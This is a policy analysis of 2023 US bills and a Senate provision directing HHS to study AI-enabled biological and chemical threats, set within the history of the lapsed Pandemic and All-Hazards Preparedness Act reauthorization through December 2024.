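A deadline of 29 March 2024 would have fallen two weeks after two related HHS deadlines. Under section 2811, the Assistant Secretary must update the countermeasures budget plan by 15 March every year. A broader countermeasures strategy has been due by 15 March of every even-numbered year since 2020. Unless HHS staff worked from drafts, the AI strategy could not have influenced the budget plan until March 2025 or the countermeasures strategy until March 2026.

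The optional risk summary would probably have taken longer. HHS writes a National Health Security Strategy every four years, and it had already released the 2023 to 2026 edition when the senators announced their bills. The National Association of County and City Health Officials described that edition as recent when advertising a conference session on it for 24 April 2023. The next regular edition, and the first that could have included the summary, was due in 2026, between 27 and 39 months after an October 2023 enactment.

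HHS could have moved faster, because the U.S. Code also provides for revisions to the strategy, but the bill did not require one. The bill mentioned only one written output, and a document published every four years was a poor place for it because AI was changing every few months.

A future edition of the strategy could have added AI without changing the document's structure. ASPR's *National Health Security Strategy 2019-2022* includes a section on technology and cyber threats. ASPR's *National Health Security Strategy 2023–2026* warns in its threat assessment that attackers can use new technologies, such as biotechnology, to harm the population. NACCHO's list of that edition's priority threats includes biotechnology and cyberattacks but not AI.

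### Would the bills have duplicated existing work?

HHS and the White House already had several duties to study biological threats. These included the Assistant Secretary's threat assessment, the National Health Security Strategy, and the work of PHEMCE, the committee that ranks threats to choose countermeasures. In December 2022, Congress also required the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy to report on biological threats every two years. The first report was due by 29 June 2024, three months after the AI strategy would have been due. The report also had to cover ways to improve preparedness with emerging technologies.

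These duties overlap with the two bills but don't mention AI. Officials could have met every one without examining AI, so supporters of the bills could reasonably argue that a specific instruction was needed. The U.S. Code also requires the White House office to avoid unnecessarily duplicating other agencies' work, and the Assistant Secretary to reduce duplication in preparedness.

The risk assessment bill handled the overlap fairly well by placing the AI work inside the existing threat assessment. The strategy bill called for a separate document with its own framework, goals and metrics, without specifying how it should fit with the National Health Security Strategy or the White House report. Congress could have required a chapter on AI in one of those documents instead, although the next regular National Health Security Strategy was not due until 2026.

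### Could HHS have done the work without new money?

Neither bill authorized appropriations, although Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called the risk assessment bill a "critical investment" in his statement of support. The pandemic influenza provision in section 2811, which uses the same phrase about strategic initiatives, did come with its own funding authorization.

Congress could still have funded the work through an annual spending law, or ASPR could have used its existing budget. A desk study or written strategy would have cost little compared with buying vaccines. Laboratory trials, repeated tests of new AI models and specialist staff would have cost more and competed with ASPR's other programmes. Without new funds, HHS would probably have reviewed other people's research. That could have been useful to Congress in 2023, when few members had seen the evidence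 set out in one place, but it would not have filled the main gap, the lack of uplift measurements.

Leaving out funding also had a political advantage. Members have fewer reasons to object to a bill that costs almost nothing when its sponsors try to add it to a larger one. It is not clear from the sponsors' public statements whether they had this in mind.

### Could HHS have tested the AI models?

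Neither bill required AI companies to give HHS their models, test results or safety records. This would have mattered less for open-source models, which ASPR staff or contractors could have downloaded and tested as often as they liked if they had the computers and expertise.

HHS could have bought the same access to the leading commercial models as any other customer. Its testers would have run into the refusals and filters that companies build into their public products. Such tests can show how well the safeguards work, but much less about what a model could do if someone got around them. Under the two bills, HHS could have asked companies for models without those filters, like the ones in Hong and colleagues' trial, but the companies could have refused.

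Markey spoke of preventing the risks "now", but neither AI bill gave HHS the means to do that. At most, the findings could have helped Congress decide whether to pass a stronger law later. Supporters could answer that the bills were meant as a first step. Markey and Eshoo's gene synthesis bill showed that they were willing to regulate companies, so they probably thought the evidence on AI did not yet justify comparable rules.

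### Did ASPR have the expertise?

The law requires the Assistant Secretary to draw on experience in emergency preparedness, biodefense and medical countermeasures, but does not require experience in AI. Testing advanced AI models is a different kind of task from running ASPR's emergency programmes.

ASPR's publications from 2026 suggest that AI-assisted weapons are still not a prominent part of its work. In its strategic plan for fiscal years 2026 to 2029, ASPR commits to regularly assessing new and emerging threats so that it buys the right countermeasures, but the plan mentions AI only as a tool, for example to improve threat assessment. *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), also from ASPR, treats AI as a cybersecurity risk for hospitals and their suppliers.

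ASPR's *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation’s Health Preparedness* (October 2026) invites applications for the National Biodefense Science Board, a 13-member committee that advises on biological and other threats. The call refers to advances in biotechnology and genetic engineering, and to members from medicine, industry and public health, but it does not mention AI. These documents show that ASPR has not made AI-assisted weapons a public priority. They do not prove that it lacks qualified staff, and some of its threat work may be classified.

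The bills partly addressed the need for outside expertise. The strategy bill required HHS to consult people who understood AI. The risk assessment bill had no such requirement, but it relied on an existing duty that involved the intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense. ASPR also had knowledge that AI companies often lacked, such as how long a countermeasure takes to develop and what happens when a hospital runs out of beds.

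This experience suited the strategy bill better than the risk assessment bill. Most of the strategy would have concerned public health goals, gaps and emergency response, which are ASPR's normal work. To assess what AI models could do, the Assistant Secretary would have needed specialists in both AI and laboratory biology, probably from outside the agency. The risk assessment bill provided no money to hire them.

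## How were the AI proposals attached to the reauthorization?

Section 407 of the Senate's reauthorization bill, S. 2333, was a short section that would have had HHS commission an outside study of how AI could threaten health security. It was not a copy of either AI bill. The Senate health committee wrote the section before the bill's introduction on 18 July 2023 and did not change its wording at the markup two days later. In the House, H.R. 4421 had no AI language as introduced, and the Democrats' alternative bill had no section on AI.

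| Text | Date | AI provision |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 4421 as introduced | 30 June 2023 | None |
| Senate committee draft | Before 18 July 2023 | Section 407 |
| S. 2333 as introduced | 18 July 2023 | Section 407, same wording |
| H.R. 4697, the Democratic alternative | 18 July 2023 | No section on AI |
| S. 2333 as reported by the committee | 6 September 2023 | Section 407, same wording |

### What section 407 would have required

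Senator Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced S. 2333 with Republicans Mitt Romney and Bill Cassidy and the committee's chair, Bernie Sanders. The U.S. Senate's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Response Act* (2023) puts the AI study at the end of Title IV, on biosecurity. Within 45 days of enactment, the HHS Secretary would have had to seek a contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that advises the government on science. The Academies would have studied the weaknesses in health security that "current or prospective use or misuse" of AI might create. Their study had to include:

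- an assessment of those weaknesses, including risks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats
- the roles, responsibilities and capabilities of HHS offices and, where relevant, other federal agencies
- a summary of federal work already under way
- present or expected gaps in those roles and capabilities
- recommendations for improving federal efforts to identify, prepare for and reduce the risks.

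The Academies would have had two years from the date of the contract to report to the Senate and House health committees. Within a year of that report, HHS would have had to tell the same committees what it had done to monitor and mitigate the risks from AI misuse.

HHS only had to "seek" a contract, because the Academies could have declined or the two sides might not have agreed on terms. The two-year deadline started on the date of the contract, so a slow negotiation would have delayed both reports without HHS breaking the law.

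Section 407 also authorized no money for the AI study, so HHS would have had to pay for it from its existing budget unless Congress provided funds separately. The committee draft, the U.S. Senate's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Response Act*, authorized $3 million for another National Academies study, on whether prizes could replace patents as a reward for developing drugs. The Academies would also have had to hold at least two public listening sessions for that study, a requirement the AI study did not have.

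### How section 407 compares with the two AI bills

| | The two AI bills | Section 407 |
|---|---|---|
| Who studies the risk | The Assistant Secretary | The National Academies, under contract to HHS |
| Who plans a response | The HHS Secretary, within 180 days | No plan required, only recommendations and a later report on HHS's actions |
| Weapons and threats named | Biological and chemical weapons, novel pathogens, and viruses and bacteria that resist treatment | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
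| Required written results | One strategy, with no required report on the risk assessment | Two reports to Congress, if HHS and the Academies agree on a contract |
| Duration | A continuing duty to assess risks, and a single strategy | One study and one follow-up report |
| Changes to section 2811 | A new subsection on AI risk, and a new coordination duty | None |

Section 407 shares some wording with the risk assessment bill. The bill gives open-source models and large language models as two examples of AI, whereas Section 407 mentions "open-source artificial intelligence models, such as large language models", which makes language models an example of open-source AI. This is inaccurate because several of the leading language models in 2023 were not open-source. The error would have done little harm, because the phrase follows "including" and does not limit the study to such models.

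The shared examples suggest that the drafters had seen each other's work or talked to the same people, but they do not show who wrote first. S. 2333 has a lower number than either Senate AI bill, but senators introduced all three within about a day of each other.

Section 407 covers a wider range of dangers, adding radiological and nuclear threats. Its wording also does not raise the question of whether "novel" applies to viruses, as the risk assessment bill does. The study would have covered the "enhancement" of biological threats, which includes using AI to make a known virus more dangerous. It would also have covered risks related to protection from those threats. The Academies could have read that as including AI-designed viruses that resist existing treatments, one of the two dangers named in the strategy bill. Like the risk assessment bill, Section 407 could also cover accidents, because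 it refers to "use or misuse".

Section 407 has close equivalents of the strategy bill's parts on HHS's duties and on gaps in its capabilities. The strategy bill would have required the Secretary to set goals, choose metrics and write strategies to close the gaps. Under section 407, the Academies would have described the gaps and recommended improvements, and HHS could have rejected the advice. HHS would have had to report afterwards on its actions, but the section would not have required it to take any.

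Several parts of the AI bills have no equivalent in section 407:

- the Assistant Secretary's continuing duty to assess AI risks
- the optional research on global biological catastrophic risks and the optional summary in the National Health Security Strategy
- the requirement to consult countermeasure developers and people who understand AI
- the legal definition of AI
- the Assistant Secretary's role in coordinating responses under an AI strategy.

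Section 407 would have stood alone rather than becoming part of the Public Health Service Act, and HHS would have had no further obligation under it after sending its follow-up report. The lack of a continuing duty matters most because AI models change quickly. Companies would probably have replaced the models the Academies described by the time Congress read about them.

The process in S. 2333 could have taken more than three years. If the President had signed the bill on 1 October 2023, HHS would have had until 15 November to seek a contract with the Academies. If both had signed the contract that day, the Academies' report would have been due by 15 November 2025 and the HHS report by 15 November 2026 at the latest. The strategy bill, if also signed on 1 October 2023, would have required a plan by 29 March 2024, more than two and a half years before the HHS report's final deadline.

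In other respects section 407 improved on the risk assessment bill. Once HHS had a contract with the Academies, each would have had to send Congress a written report, whereas the risk assessment bill did not require ASPR to report to anyone. The Academies could also have brought together specialists in AI and laboratory biology, whom ASPR would probably have had to find outside the agency. The summary of existing federal work would have helped Congress see where a new programme might duplicate an old one.

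Neither approach would have guaranteed a measurement of uplift. Section 407 did not require experiments, and the contract would not have given the Academies the right to see AI companies' unreleased models or internal test results. A panel reviewing published research in 2024 could have used demonstrations such as the MIT classroom exercise, but not the controlled laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in 2026.

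Section 407 was arguably better designed than the strategy bill for understanding the risk, because it listed the questions and called for written answers. But its first step was a study that could take two years, so it was a poor substitute for anyone who wanted HHS to start preparing.

### What happened to the gene synthesis proposals

The same title of S. 2333 also addressed the dispute over synthetic DNA, and on this issue the committee's text followed one of the separate bills much more closely. Section 405 would have directed HHS to update its 2010 screening guidance within a year, keep a list of sequences of concern and review the industry, which were the main elements of the bill Budd had backed with Hickenlooper. The section would also have offered technical help to companies that asked for it.

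Section 405 directed HHS to make recommendations, which companies could have ignored. It did not include the mandatory screening that Markey and Eshoo wanted. On both AI and DNA synthesis, the committee chose provisions that placed duties on HHS but not on private companies. This may have made the bill easier for both parties to support, although the texts do not include the committee's reasons.

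Section 405 does not mention AI, but its new guidance could have covered AI-designed sequences. HHS would have had to take account of "scientific and technological advancements" in the guidance and to cover sequences that might contribute to toxicity or the ability to cause disease. Section 401 would similarly have extended federal controls on listed pathogens and toxins to synthetic versions with the same dangerous characteristics, regardless of the tool used to design them.

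### What changed at the Senate markup

The committee approved the bill on 20 July 2023 with a substitute that replaced the whole text. The version that Sanders reported to the Senate on 6 September prints the introduced text first, struck out, followed by the replacement in italics.

The committee made many changes to the bill, including correcting small errors and adding section 212, on a programme to prepare for emerging pathogens. It left section 407, the AI study, unchanged, and that section also matches the earlier committee draft. The study was therefore part of the negotiated bill from the start and was not added by amendment at the markup.

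The reported text does not show whether a senator offered a different AI amendment and then withdrew it or lost the vote, or who proposed the changes that the committee accepted. As committee members, Markey and Budd could have tried to replace section 407 with something closer to their own bills. They may have been satisfied with the study or decided not to reopen a bipartisan agreement. They may also have helped write section 407, since committee members often negotiate text before a markup. The overlap in wording is consistent with that but does not prove it.

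Neither AI bill became its own section in S. 2333. The Senate HELP Committee's section-by-section summary of its draft, *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness And Response Act (PAHPARA)*, mentions AI only in its entry for section 407. The entry on the National Health Security Strategy covers medical readiness, the blood supply, places where disease spreads easily, and natural disasters.

The draft also changed the threat awareness duty in section 2811, which the risk assessment bill had used as its starting point. It added the director of the White House pandemic office to the officials involved but did not add AI to the threats they had to consider. The draft did not change the coordination duty that the strategy bill would have expanded.

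After the committee reported the bill, it went onto the Senate's calendar, the list of measures that the full chamber may take up. Legilist's bill-tracking entry, *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Response Act* (2023), shows no later action. Being on the calendar does not give a bill a date for debate, and only 24 days remained before many PAHPA provisions expired.

### The House bills

Representative Richard Hudson, a North Carolina Republican, introduced H.R. 4421 on 30 June, more than two weeks before Eshoo introduced the House version of the risk assessment bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Preparing for All Hazards and Pathogens Reauthorization Act* (2023) does not mention AI, although it amends both sections where AI language would most naturally have gone.

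In section 2802, on the National Health Security Strategy, the bill adds "including by protecting against cybersecurity threats" to one of the strategy's goals. The drafters needed only those six words to bring a new technology into the strategy. The addition might have led HHS to consider AI-assisted attacks on hospital computers, but it does not address the use of AI to make a biological weapon.

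In section 2811, H.R. 4421 gives the Assistant Secretary a new duty to coordinate with other agencies on the Strategic National Stockpile. It also raises the authorization for work on pandemic influenza and other serious threats from $250 million to about $328 million a year, but does not extend that work to AI.

A new advisory committee for PHEMCE, the body that ranks threats when choosing countermeasures, follows the same pattern. H.R. 4421 reserves seats for experts in developing, stockpiling and supplying countermeasures, and in planning for medical disasters. It reserves none for a specialist in AI or computing, although congressional leaders could have chosen one for any of their four appointments.

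Representative Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, introduced the alternative, H.R. 4697, on 18 July with 22 cosponsors, including Eshoo, who introduced her AI bill the same day. But the bill, the *Protecting PAHPA Act of 2023* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023), has no section on AI, and its changes to the National Health Security Strategy and the Assistant Secretary's duties do not mention AI. It goes further than Hudson's bill on cybersecurity, with a separate goal of helping hospitals and local communities withstand cyberattacks.

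The simplest explanation is that the Democrats started from Hudson's text. Many sections of H.R. 4697 copy his word for word, and one mistakenly refers to his bill by name instead of their own. They focused their changes on areas such as public health data, drug supply and larger funding authorizations. Eshoo supported both H.R. 4697 and her AI bill, but the first did not include the second. She may have hoped to add the AI bill later or preferred to keep it separate.

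The introduced text of H.R. 4421 shows only the House's starting position, since members could have proposed AI language at the committee's July markup or for the companion bill, H.R. 4420. Still, supporters of an AI provision started at a disadvantage, because the Senate's text included a study from the beginning and Hudson's bill had no equivalent. Both chambers must pass identical text, so senators would have needed the House to accept section 407 or agree to a substitute.

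### Why the separate bills show no further action

The official records of the two AI bills, S. 2399 and S. 2346, end at their referral to committee. This does not show whether the committees ignored the idea, because a bill's record does not change when a committee puts similar provisions into a larger bill. A reader who looked up only these two bills would not learn that section 407 existed.

Automated tracking does not reliably solve this problem. Bill Sponsor, a site that carries the U.S. House of Representatives text of H.R. 4421, matches sections across bills only when their wording is identical. It could not have connected the AI bills with section 407, which covers the same subject in different language. It also shows no link for H.R. 4421, even though H.R. 4697 repeats sections of it word for word.

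Once section 407 was in S. 2333, the Senate committee had less reason to spend time on separate AI bills. But most bills never get a committee vote, so these two might have stalled anyway. The larger House bill, H.R. 4421, began without any AI text, so there is less reason to think that it had absorbed Eshoo's proposal.

The Johns Hopkins center welcomed the strategy bill and separately urged Congress to renew PAHPA. Section 407 would have met only part of the first request. If Congress had passed S. 2333 with that section as its response to AI, HHS would have had to try to commission a study, but it would not have had to write the AI strategy that the center had endorsed.

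## Why did the law lapse in September 2023?

Many PAHPA provisions expired on 30 September 2023 because neither chamber had voted on a renewal by then. The best-documented reason for the delay is a dispute in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Democrats wanted the renewal to address drug shortages and Republicans wanted to handle them separately. The parties also disagreed about funding, the CDC and the lessons of COVID-19. The lapse was only partial. Congress kept funding the main grants to hospitals and health departments, and a series of stopgap laws preserved several emergency powers until 31 December 2024. The AI study was only a proposal in the Senate bill, so extending existing provisions did not put it into effect.

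### The party-line votes in the House

Earlier renewals had met little opposition. The House passed the 2013 renewal by 370 votes to 28 and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent, according to *Reauthorizing PAHPA* (Keyes and Zinberg, 2023), a policy brief for the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank that favours private-sector solutions. Both chambers passed the 2019 renewal by voice vote.

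On 13 July 2023 the House health subcommittee approved H.R. 4421, which covered ASPR's programmes, by 17 to 11, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee Republicans. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the full committee's senior Democrat, objected that Congress had never considered a partisan renewal of the law (Pallone 2023, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*).

Six days later, the full committee approved H.R. 4421 by 28 votes to 23 (LegiPlex, *Us Congress House Bill HB4421*). It also approved H.R. 4420, on the CDC's preparedness programmes, by 27 to 22 (The Lobby News, *Preparedness and Response Reauthorization Act*). Axios (2023) reported both as party-line votes and called the exchanges over PAHPA the most heated of the day. Every Democrat on the committee backed the alternative bill, H.R. 4697, according to Pallone. Representative Kim Schrier offered it as an amendment,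 but the committee rejected it, the AAMC reported.

| Measure | Full committee vote, 19 July 2023 |
|---|---|
| H.R. 4421, renewing ASPR programmes | 28–23 |
| H.R. 4420, renewing CDC preparedness programmes | 27–22 |
| Amendment to H.R. 4420, keeping CDC programmes at existing authorization levels | 26–22 |
| H.R. 4381, on votes in Congress to end health emergencies | 28–21 |
| H.R. 3813, on Senate confirmation of the CDC director | 27–20 |
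| H.R. 4529, on how the CDC writes guidance | 25–21 |

Dan Crenshaw and Anna Eshoo, the two lead House sponsors of the risk assessment bill, were on opposite sides of this dispute. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Roll Call Vote # 17* (2023), taken one day after they introduced the bill, lists Crenshaw in favour of the amendment about CDC funding levels and Eshoo against it.

### The quarrel over drug shortages

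The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had repeatedly asked Congress for more authority to deal with drug shortages. By mid-June, House Republicans were refusing to consider its proposals as part of PAHPA, Inside Health Policy reported. Some of the scarce drugs were cancer treatments, and Democrats saw the renewal as a chance to act quickly because Congress was expected to pass it that autumn. Representative Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, urged the committee to do what was right for patients "today".

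According to NACCHO, the subcommittee rejected amendments to make the origin of drug ingredients more transparent and to require manufacturers to report sustained spikes in demand for critical medicines. In *Democrats Blast Republicans’ “Unconscionable” Failure to Act on National Drug Shortage Crisis* (2023), House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats counted five shortage proposals that the Republican bills had left out.

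Republicans wanted a renewal with few additions. Richard Hudson, who sponsored both House bills, argued that the committee had to move ahead because the pandemic had shown that the law needed changes. The committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, promised to work with Democrats on a separate draft on drug shortages. Keyes and Zinberg defended this approach more fully, arguing that the root causes of drug shortages predated the pandemic and fell outside PAHPA's scope, and that too little time remained before the deadline for major changes.

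Democrats replied, in a statement archived by Vote Smart, that all previous PAHPA laws had included FDA policy. Earlier renewals did change FDA rules, but mainly those for medical countermeasures, whereas the 2023 proposals also concerned ordinary medicines that hospitals use every day. Republicans did address some supply problems in the renewal. The Congressional Research Service noted that their bill, H.R. 4421, included provisions on ASPR's role in medical supply chains.

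Other members also saw the renewal as a way to pass larger measures. Representative Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, offered an amendment to add the VALID Act, which would have changed how the FDA regulates diagnostic tests. She withdrew it after members spoke both for and against it. Republicans could reasonably worry that accepting one addition would invite others.

Each side blamed the other for the deadlock. Axios reported after the subcommittee vote that Pallone accused committee Republicans of giving in to their party's far right, while Hudson said Democrats were "playing games". But Hudson also said that Eshoo, who led for Democrats on the bill, had raised some "legitimate concerns", which suggests the two sides were still talking.

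Republicans released their shortage draft on 28 July. BioSpace's *House Republicans Propose Drug Shortage Legislation After Gutting Democrats’ Bill* reports that the draft aimed to make the FDA more accountable and give makers of generic drugs more flexibility. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone on E&C Committee Republicans’ Drug Shortages Discussion Draft* (2023), Pallone called it insufficient and complained that Republicans had released it on the first day of the August recess. On 14 September, 16 days before the deadline, the health subcommittee held a hearing on shortage bills. Pallone noted that Democrats had proposed three of them during the PAHPA debate. By then, the parties disagreed at least partly about which bill should include the measures, rather than whether Congress should consider them.

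The evidence for this cause is strong. Both parties described the dispute in the same terms at the time, and a year later the Congressional Research Service named the renewal's scope as a key point of debate. In autumn 2024, Axios' *The expiring programs Congress needs to address* still gave the shortage dispute as a reason for the delay.

### Funding, the CDC and distrust after COVID-19

The committee also disagreed about funding. The House bills capped many programmes at their current authorization or appropriation, whichever was lower, according to *House Energy and Commerce Full Committee Markup on Health Bills* (Botello, 2023), an account for the association of local health departments. Representative Jeff Duncan, a South Carolina Republican, proposed the amendment that held CDC programmes at existing levels. Eshoo said the Republican bill underfunded preparedness and ignored the lessons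 of Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. Democrats also objected to a new industry advisory panel and to a rule requiring BARDA to sign contracts of at least five years when buying products for an emergency.

At the same meeting, the committee approved three bills on oversight of the CDC and emergency powers:

- H.R. 3813 would have required Senate confirmation of any CDC director appointed on or after 1 June 2023, and would have treated the director as acting until then. An existing law set the requirement to begin in January 2025.
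- H.R. 4381 would have had Congress vote on whether a public health emergency was still justified after six months, and every six months after that.
- H.R. 4529 would have made the CDC adopt rules for writing its guidance, including a role for the public.

Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who sponsored H.R. 3813, said the bill would better prepare the CDC for a pandemic. Pallone replied that it undermined the Biden administration and would leave the agency without a permanent director. Botello wrote that local health departments feared H.R. 4381 would bring politics into decisions about health threats, and that H.R. 4529 could delay CDC guidance or weaken its scientific basis.

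These bills probably made a difficult negotiation worse, but there is little evidence that they caused the lapse. NEHA's *The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Reauthorization Act* (2023) describes them as additions to the House's work on the renewal, yet they were separate bills, so a Democrat could have voted for the renewal and against all three. Even Keyes and Zinberg, who thought the CDC had failed repeatedly during the pandemic, wanted Congress to reform it outside PAHPA. But they also suggested that Congress might use the renewal to stop the federal government from using preparedness grants to promote mandates and lockdowns.

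Several observers saw disagreement over COVID-19 as a deeper cause. In *Pathway to PAHPA Reauthorization*, written for the National Health Council, a coalition of patient groups, Pinn (2023) blamed partisan disagreement over the pandemic for complicating a routine renewal. Keyes and Zinberg agreed that lawmakers' differing views of the pandemic were part of the reason. Pallone said the government had been unprepared and had still not done enough. Keyes and Zinberg rejected the idea that a lack of federal resources was to blame and called the problems "failures of execution". Members who shared Pallone's view would want to give health agencies more money and authority, while those who agreed with Keyes and Zinberg would want to limit both.

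It is hard to separate the effect of this distrust from that of the specific quarrels over money and shortages. The parties still cooperated on some health legislation. On the day of the PAHPA votes, the same committee unanimously approved a renewal of the SUPPORT Act, the main federal law on opioid addiction, after the parties compromised on what to add. On PAHPA itself, the Senate health committee reached a bipartisan agreement within a day of the House vote.

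### Two different bills and no floor vote

The Senate committee approved S. 2333 by 17 votes to 3. Unlike the House bills, it had a full title on drug shortages, which Keyes and Zinberg described as similar to the House Democrats' proposals but less aggressive. It would also have expanded wastewater testing for disease, created a national board on public health data, funded at least 12 high-containment laboratories and set up a voluntary system for reporting laboratory accidents. The House bills stayed closer to existing law, although both chambers wanted BARDA to develop countermeasures against viruses that could cause a pandemic.

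The House and Senate committees were far apart on whether manufacturers should have to report increased demand. On 13 July the House subcommittee rejected the amendment on reporting spikes in demand. A week later the Senate committee adopted one that directed manufacturers to notify the FDA when they might not be able to meet increased demand, according to the National Association of Counties' *Senate HELP and House Energy and Commerce pass PAHPA reauthorizations*. Even if both chambers had passed their bills, they would still have had to settle the dispute that split the House committee.

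Pinn reported the Senate vote without naming the three senators who voted no or giving their reasons. They may have opposed the shortage title, the cost or something else, so the vote count alone doesn't show whether any of them objected to the AI study in section 407.

Neither chamber held a floor vote, so the differences between the chambers never became the immediate obstacle. The House had passed both earlier renewals under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. Every committee Democrat backed a different bill, so H.R. 4421 had little chance of reaching that threshold. Republican leaders could have used the ordinary procedure, but that would have taken more floor time and relied on a narrow majority. Some Republicans were also unhappy with the renewal. Conservatives including Chip Roy of Texas later said they would oppose a renewal unless it cut funding and created a commission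 on vaccine liability.

S. 2333 had broader support, but the committee did not formally report it until 6 September. Congress was then trying to avoid a government shutdown. It passed a continuing resolution on the last possible day, 30 September, by 335 votes to 91 in the House and 88 to 9 in the Senate, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *House Report 118-965*. Three days later the House removed its Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, and did not elect Mike Johnson to replace him until 25 October. The vacancy held up work in the House that autumn, but it did not cause the lapse, which had already happened.

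The crowded calendar is a plausible but unproven cause of the lapse. S. 2333 was still number 202 on the U.S. Senate calendar when the 118th Congress ended, and a bill's official history does not record why leaders left it there.

The SUPPORT Act had the same deadline and, unlike PAHPA, unanimous support in the House committee, but Congress did not renew it in time either. A year later, Axios attributed the delay mainly to the lack of a legislative vehicle rather than to disagreement over the contents. This suggests that Congress might have missed the PAHPA deadline even if the House committee had agreed on a bill, as it had for both earlier PAHPA renewals. The party split better explains why the renewal made so little progress after the deadline.

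### Was AI part of the dispute?

Axios, the AAMC, NACCHO, Pallone, Pinn and the Congressional Research Service each described what divided the parties, and none mentioned AI. Keyes and Zinberg were looking for provisions outside PAHPA's usual scope, but their list of the Senate bill's most notable additions did not include the AI study. At the Senate markup, Ted Budd, a sponsor of both AI bills, joined Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, on a successful amendment about managing the Strategic National Stockpile.

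The larger bill failed for reasons unrelated to AI, and the AI study failed with it. There is no public evidence that the study lost the bill any votes. Some members may have objected to it privately, and House Republicans, who wanted few additions to the renewal, might have resisted it if the chambers had negotiated a final text.

### What expired and what continued

The lapse did not affect permanent parts of the law, including the Assistant Secretary's duty to assess threats, so HHS could still have studied AI and biological weapons.

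The authorizations of appropriations, the largest group, did expire, but this did not stop the programmes. In March 2024 Congress funded the Hospital Preparedness Program and the CDC's grants to health departments for the rest of fiscal year 2024, in Public Law 118-47. The hospital programme had received $240 million for fiscal year 2023, and the CDC had distributed more than $561 million to health departments for fiscal year 2022, according to Keyes and Zinberg.

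The third group consisted of powers and committees with actual end dates, so a lapse could have had an immediate legal effect. Congress prevented this by postponing the dates in its stopgap and annual spending laws. President Biden signed the first of these laws on 30 September, the day the provisions were due to expire.

| Law | Enacted | Provisions extended through |
|---|---|---|
| Public Law 118-15 | September 2023 | 17 November 2023 |
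| Public Law 118-22 | November 2023 | 19 January 2024 |
| Public Law 118-35 | January 2024 | 8 March 2024 |
| Public Law 118-42 | March 2024 | 31 December 2024 |

The Congressional Research Service counted seven provisions in the last of these extensions, including the staff reassignment power and the three advisory committees for at-risk groups. The AAMC named two others from the previous extension: the power to hire directly for the National Disaster Medical System and authorities for BARDA's partnerships with companies. Axios described exemptions from freedom of information and antitrust law that let medical companies limit the information they share. These are probably the BARDA authorities the AAMC meant. If each committee and each exemption is counted separately, the total is seven.

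Axios observed that continued funding under the extensions made a full renewal less urgent but left policy changes on hold. Members who wanted only to keep existing programmes running could get most of what they wanted from a spending law.

Supporters of the AI study could not get it through an extension, because moving an expiration date later can preserve an existing power but cannot create a new duty. Congress could have added section 407 to a spending law as new text, but none of the four laws that extended PAHPA provisions included it.

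### The letters for a full renewal

Health organizations kept asking for more than extensions. In autumn 2023 a large coalition wrote to the leaders of both chambers, asking for a five-year renewal before the end of the year in "the next moving legislative vehicle". The letter appears in *AHA, Others Urge Congress to Reauthorize Health Care Preparedness Law*, from ASHE, a society of hospital engineers. The letter must have been written between 25 October and 17 November, because it addresses Johnson as Speaker and refers to the first stopgap as still in force.

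The signatories included the American Hospital Association, the American Public Health Association and many drug companies. Some of the companies, such as Emergent BioSolutions, Bavarian Nordic and SIGA Technologies, sell countermeasures to the government and had a commercial interest in a stable law. Three of the four organisations that had endorsed the risk assessment bill also signed: the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Federation of American Scientists and the Institute for Progress.

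The coalition warned in its letter that threats to the country's health were changing rapidly, but it did not mention AI or drug shortages, or choose between the House and Senate bills. These omissions probably helped its varied members agree on a text, but they meant the letter offered Congress no way to resolve the dispute holding up the renewal.

On 16 January 2024 the AAMC and 125 other organizations sent a similar letter, again asking for a five-year renewal in the next suitable bill. In March, Congress instead moved the end dates to 31 December 2024. That autumn, a lobbyist who worked on PAHPA told Axios that Congress might extend the same provisions for another two years in its next funding deal, and that most other decisions would probably wait until after the November election.

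## Why did the December 2024 attempt to renew it fail?

The renewal failed because congressional leaders had put it inside a 1,547-page spending bill, H.R. 10445, which House Republicans abandoned a day after its release. Elon Musk and Donald Trump, then president-elect, had attacked the bill for its size, its cost and its concessions to Democrats. There is little sign that either was trying to stop the PAHPA renewal in particular. The negotiated PAHPA title contained nothing on AI, so the AI study would not have become law even if Congress had passed the package.

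### How the renewal got into a spending bill

The stopgap law that funded the government ran out on Friday 20 December 2024, and the latest extension of PAHPA's temporary powers ended on 31 December. Government Executive (2024) reported that Congress had decided to leave full-year spending bills until Trump took office and a new, Republican-controlled Congress was sworn in. Congress therefore needed another stopgap, known as a continuing resolution, which would probably be the last must-pass bill of the 118th Congress. Health organizations had been asking since autumn 2023 for PAHPA to be renewed through such a bill.

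Negotiators wrote a large health package to go with it. A draft dated the evening of 16 December has ten titles. They cover Medicaid, Medicare, child welfare, the opioid law known as the SUPPORT Act, and new rules for pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run prescription drug plans for insurers and employers. PAHPA is Title VI, which has 31 sections besides the one that names it. It is called the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Response Act, the same name as S. 2333, the bill Bernie Sanders reported to the U.S. Senate in September 2023.

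The rest of H.R. 10445 included about $100 billion in disaster aid, $10 billion for farmers, recycling programmes and a set of bills on China, one of which would have restricted American investment in sensitive technologies there, according to *House Files Three-Month Government Funding Patch* (2024), a summary by the lobbying firm Thorn Run Partners. *Continuing Resolution to Fund the Federal Government Until March 14 Introduced* (2024), written by the American Association of Airport Executives for its members, says that such additions made up the vast majority of the document.

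### What the negotiators settled

The renewal would have extended most programmes for only about two years, to 31 December 2026, though it would have authorized Project BioShield through 2034. H.R. 4421, the 2023 House bill, would have renewed ASPR's programmes through fiscal year 2028, and the health coalition had also asked for five years.

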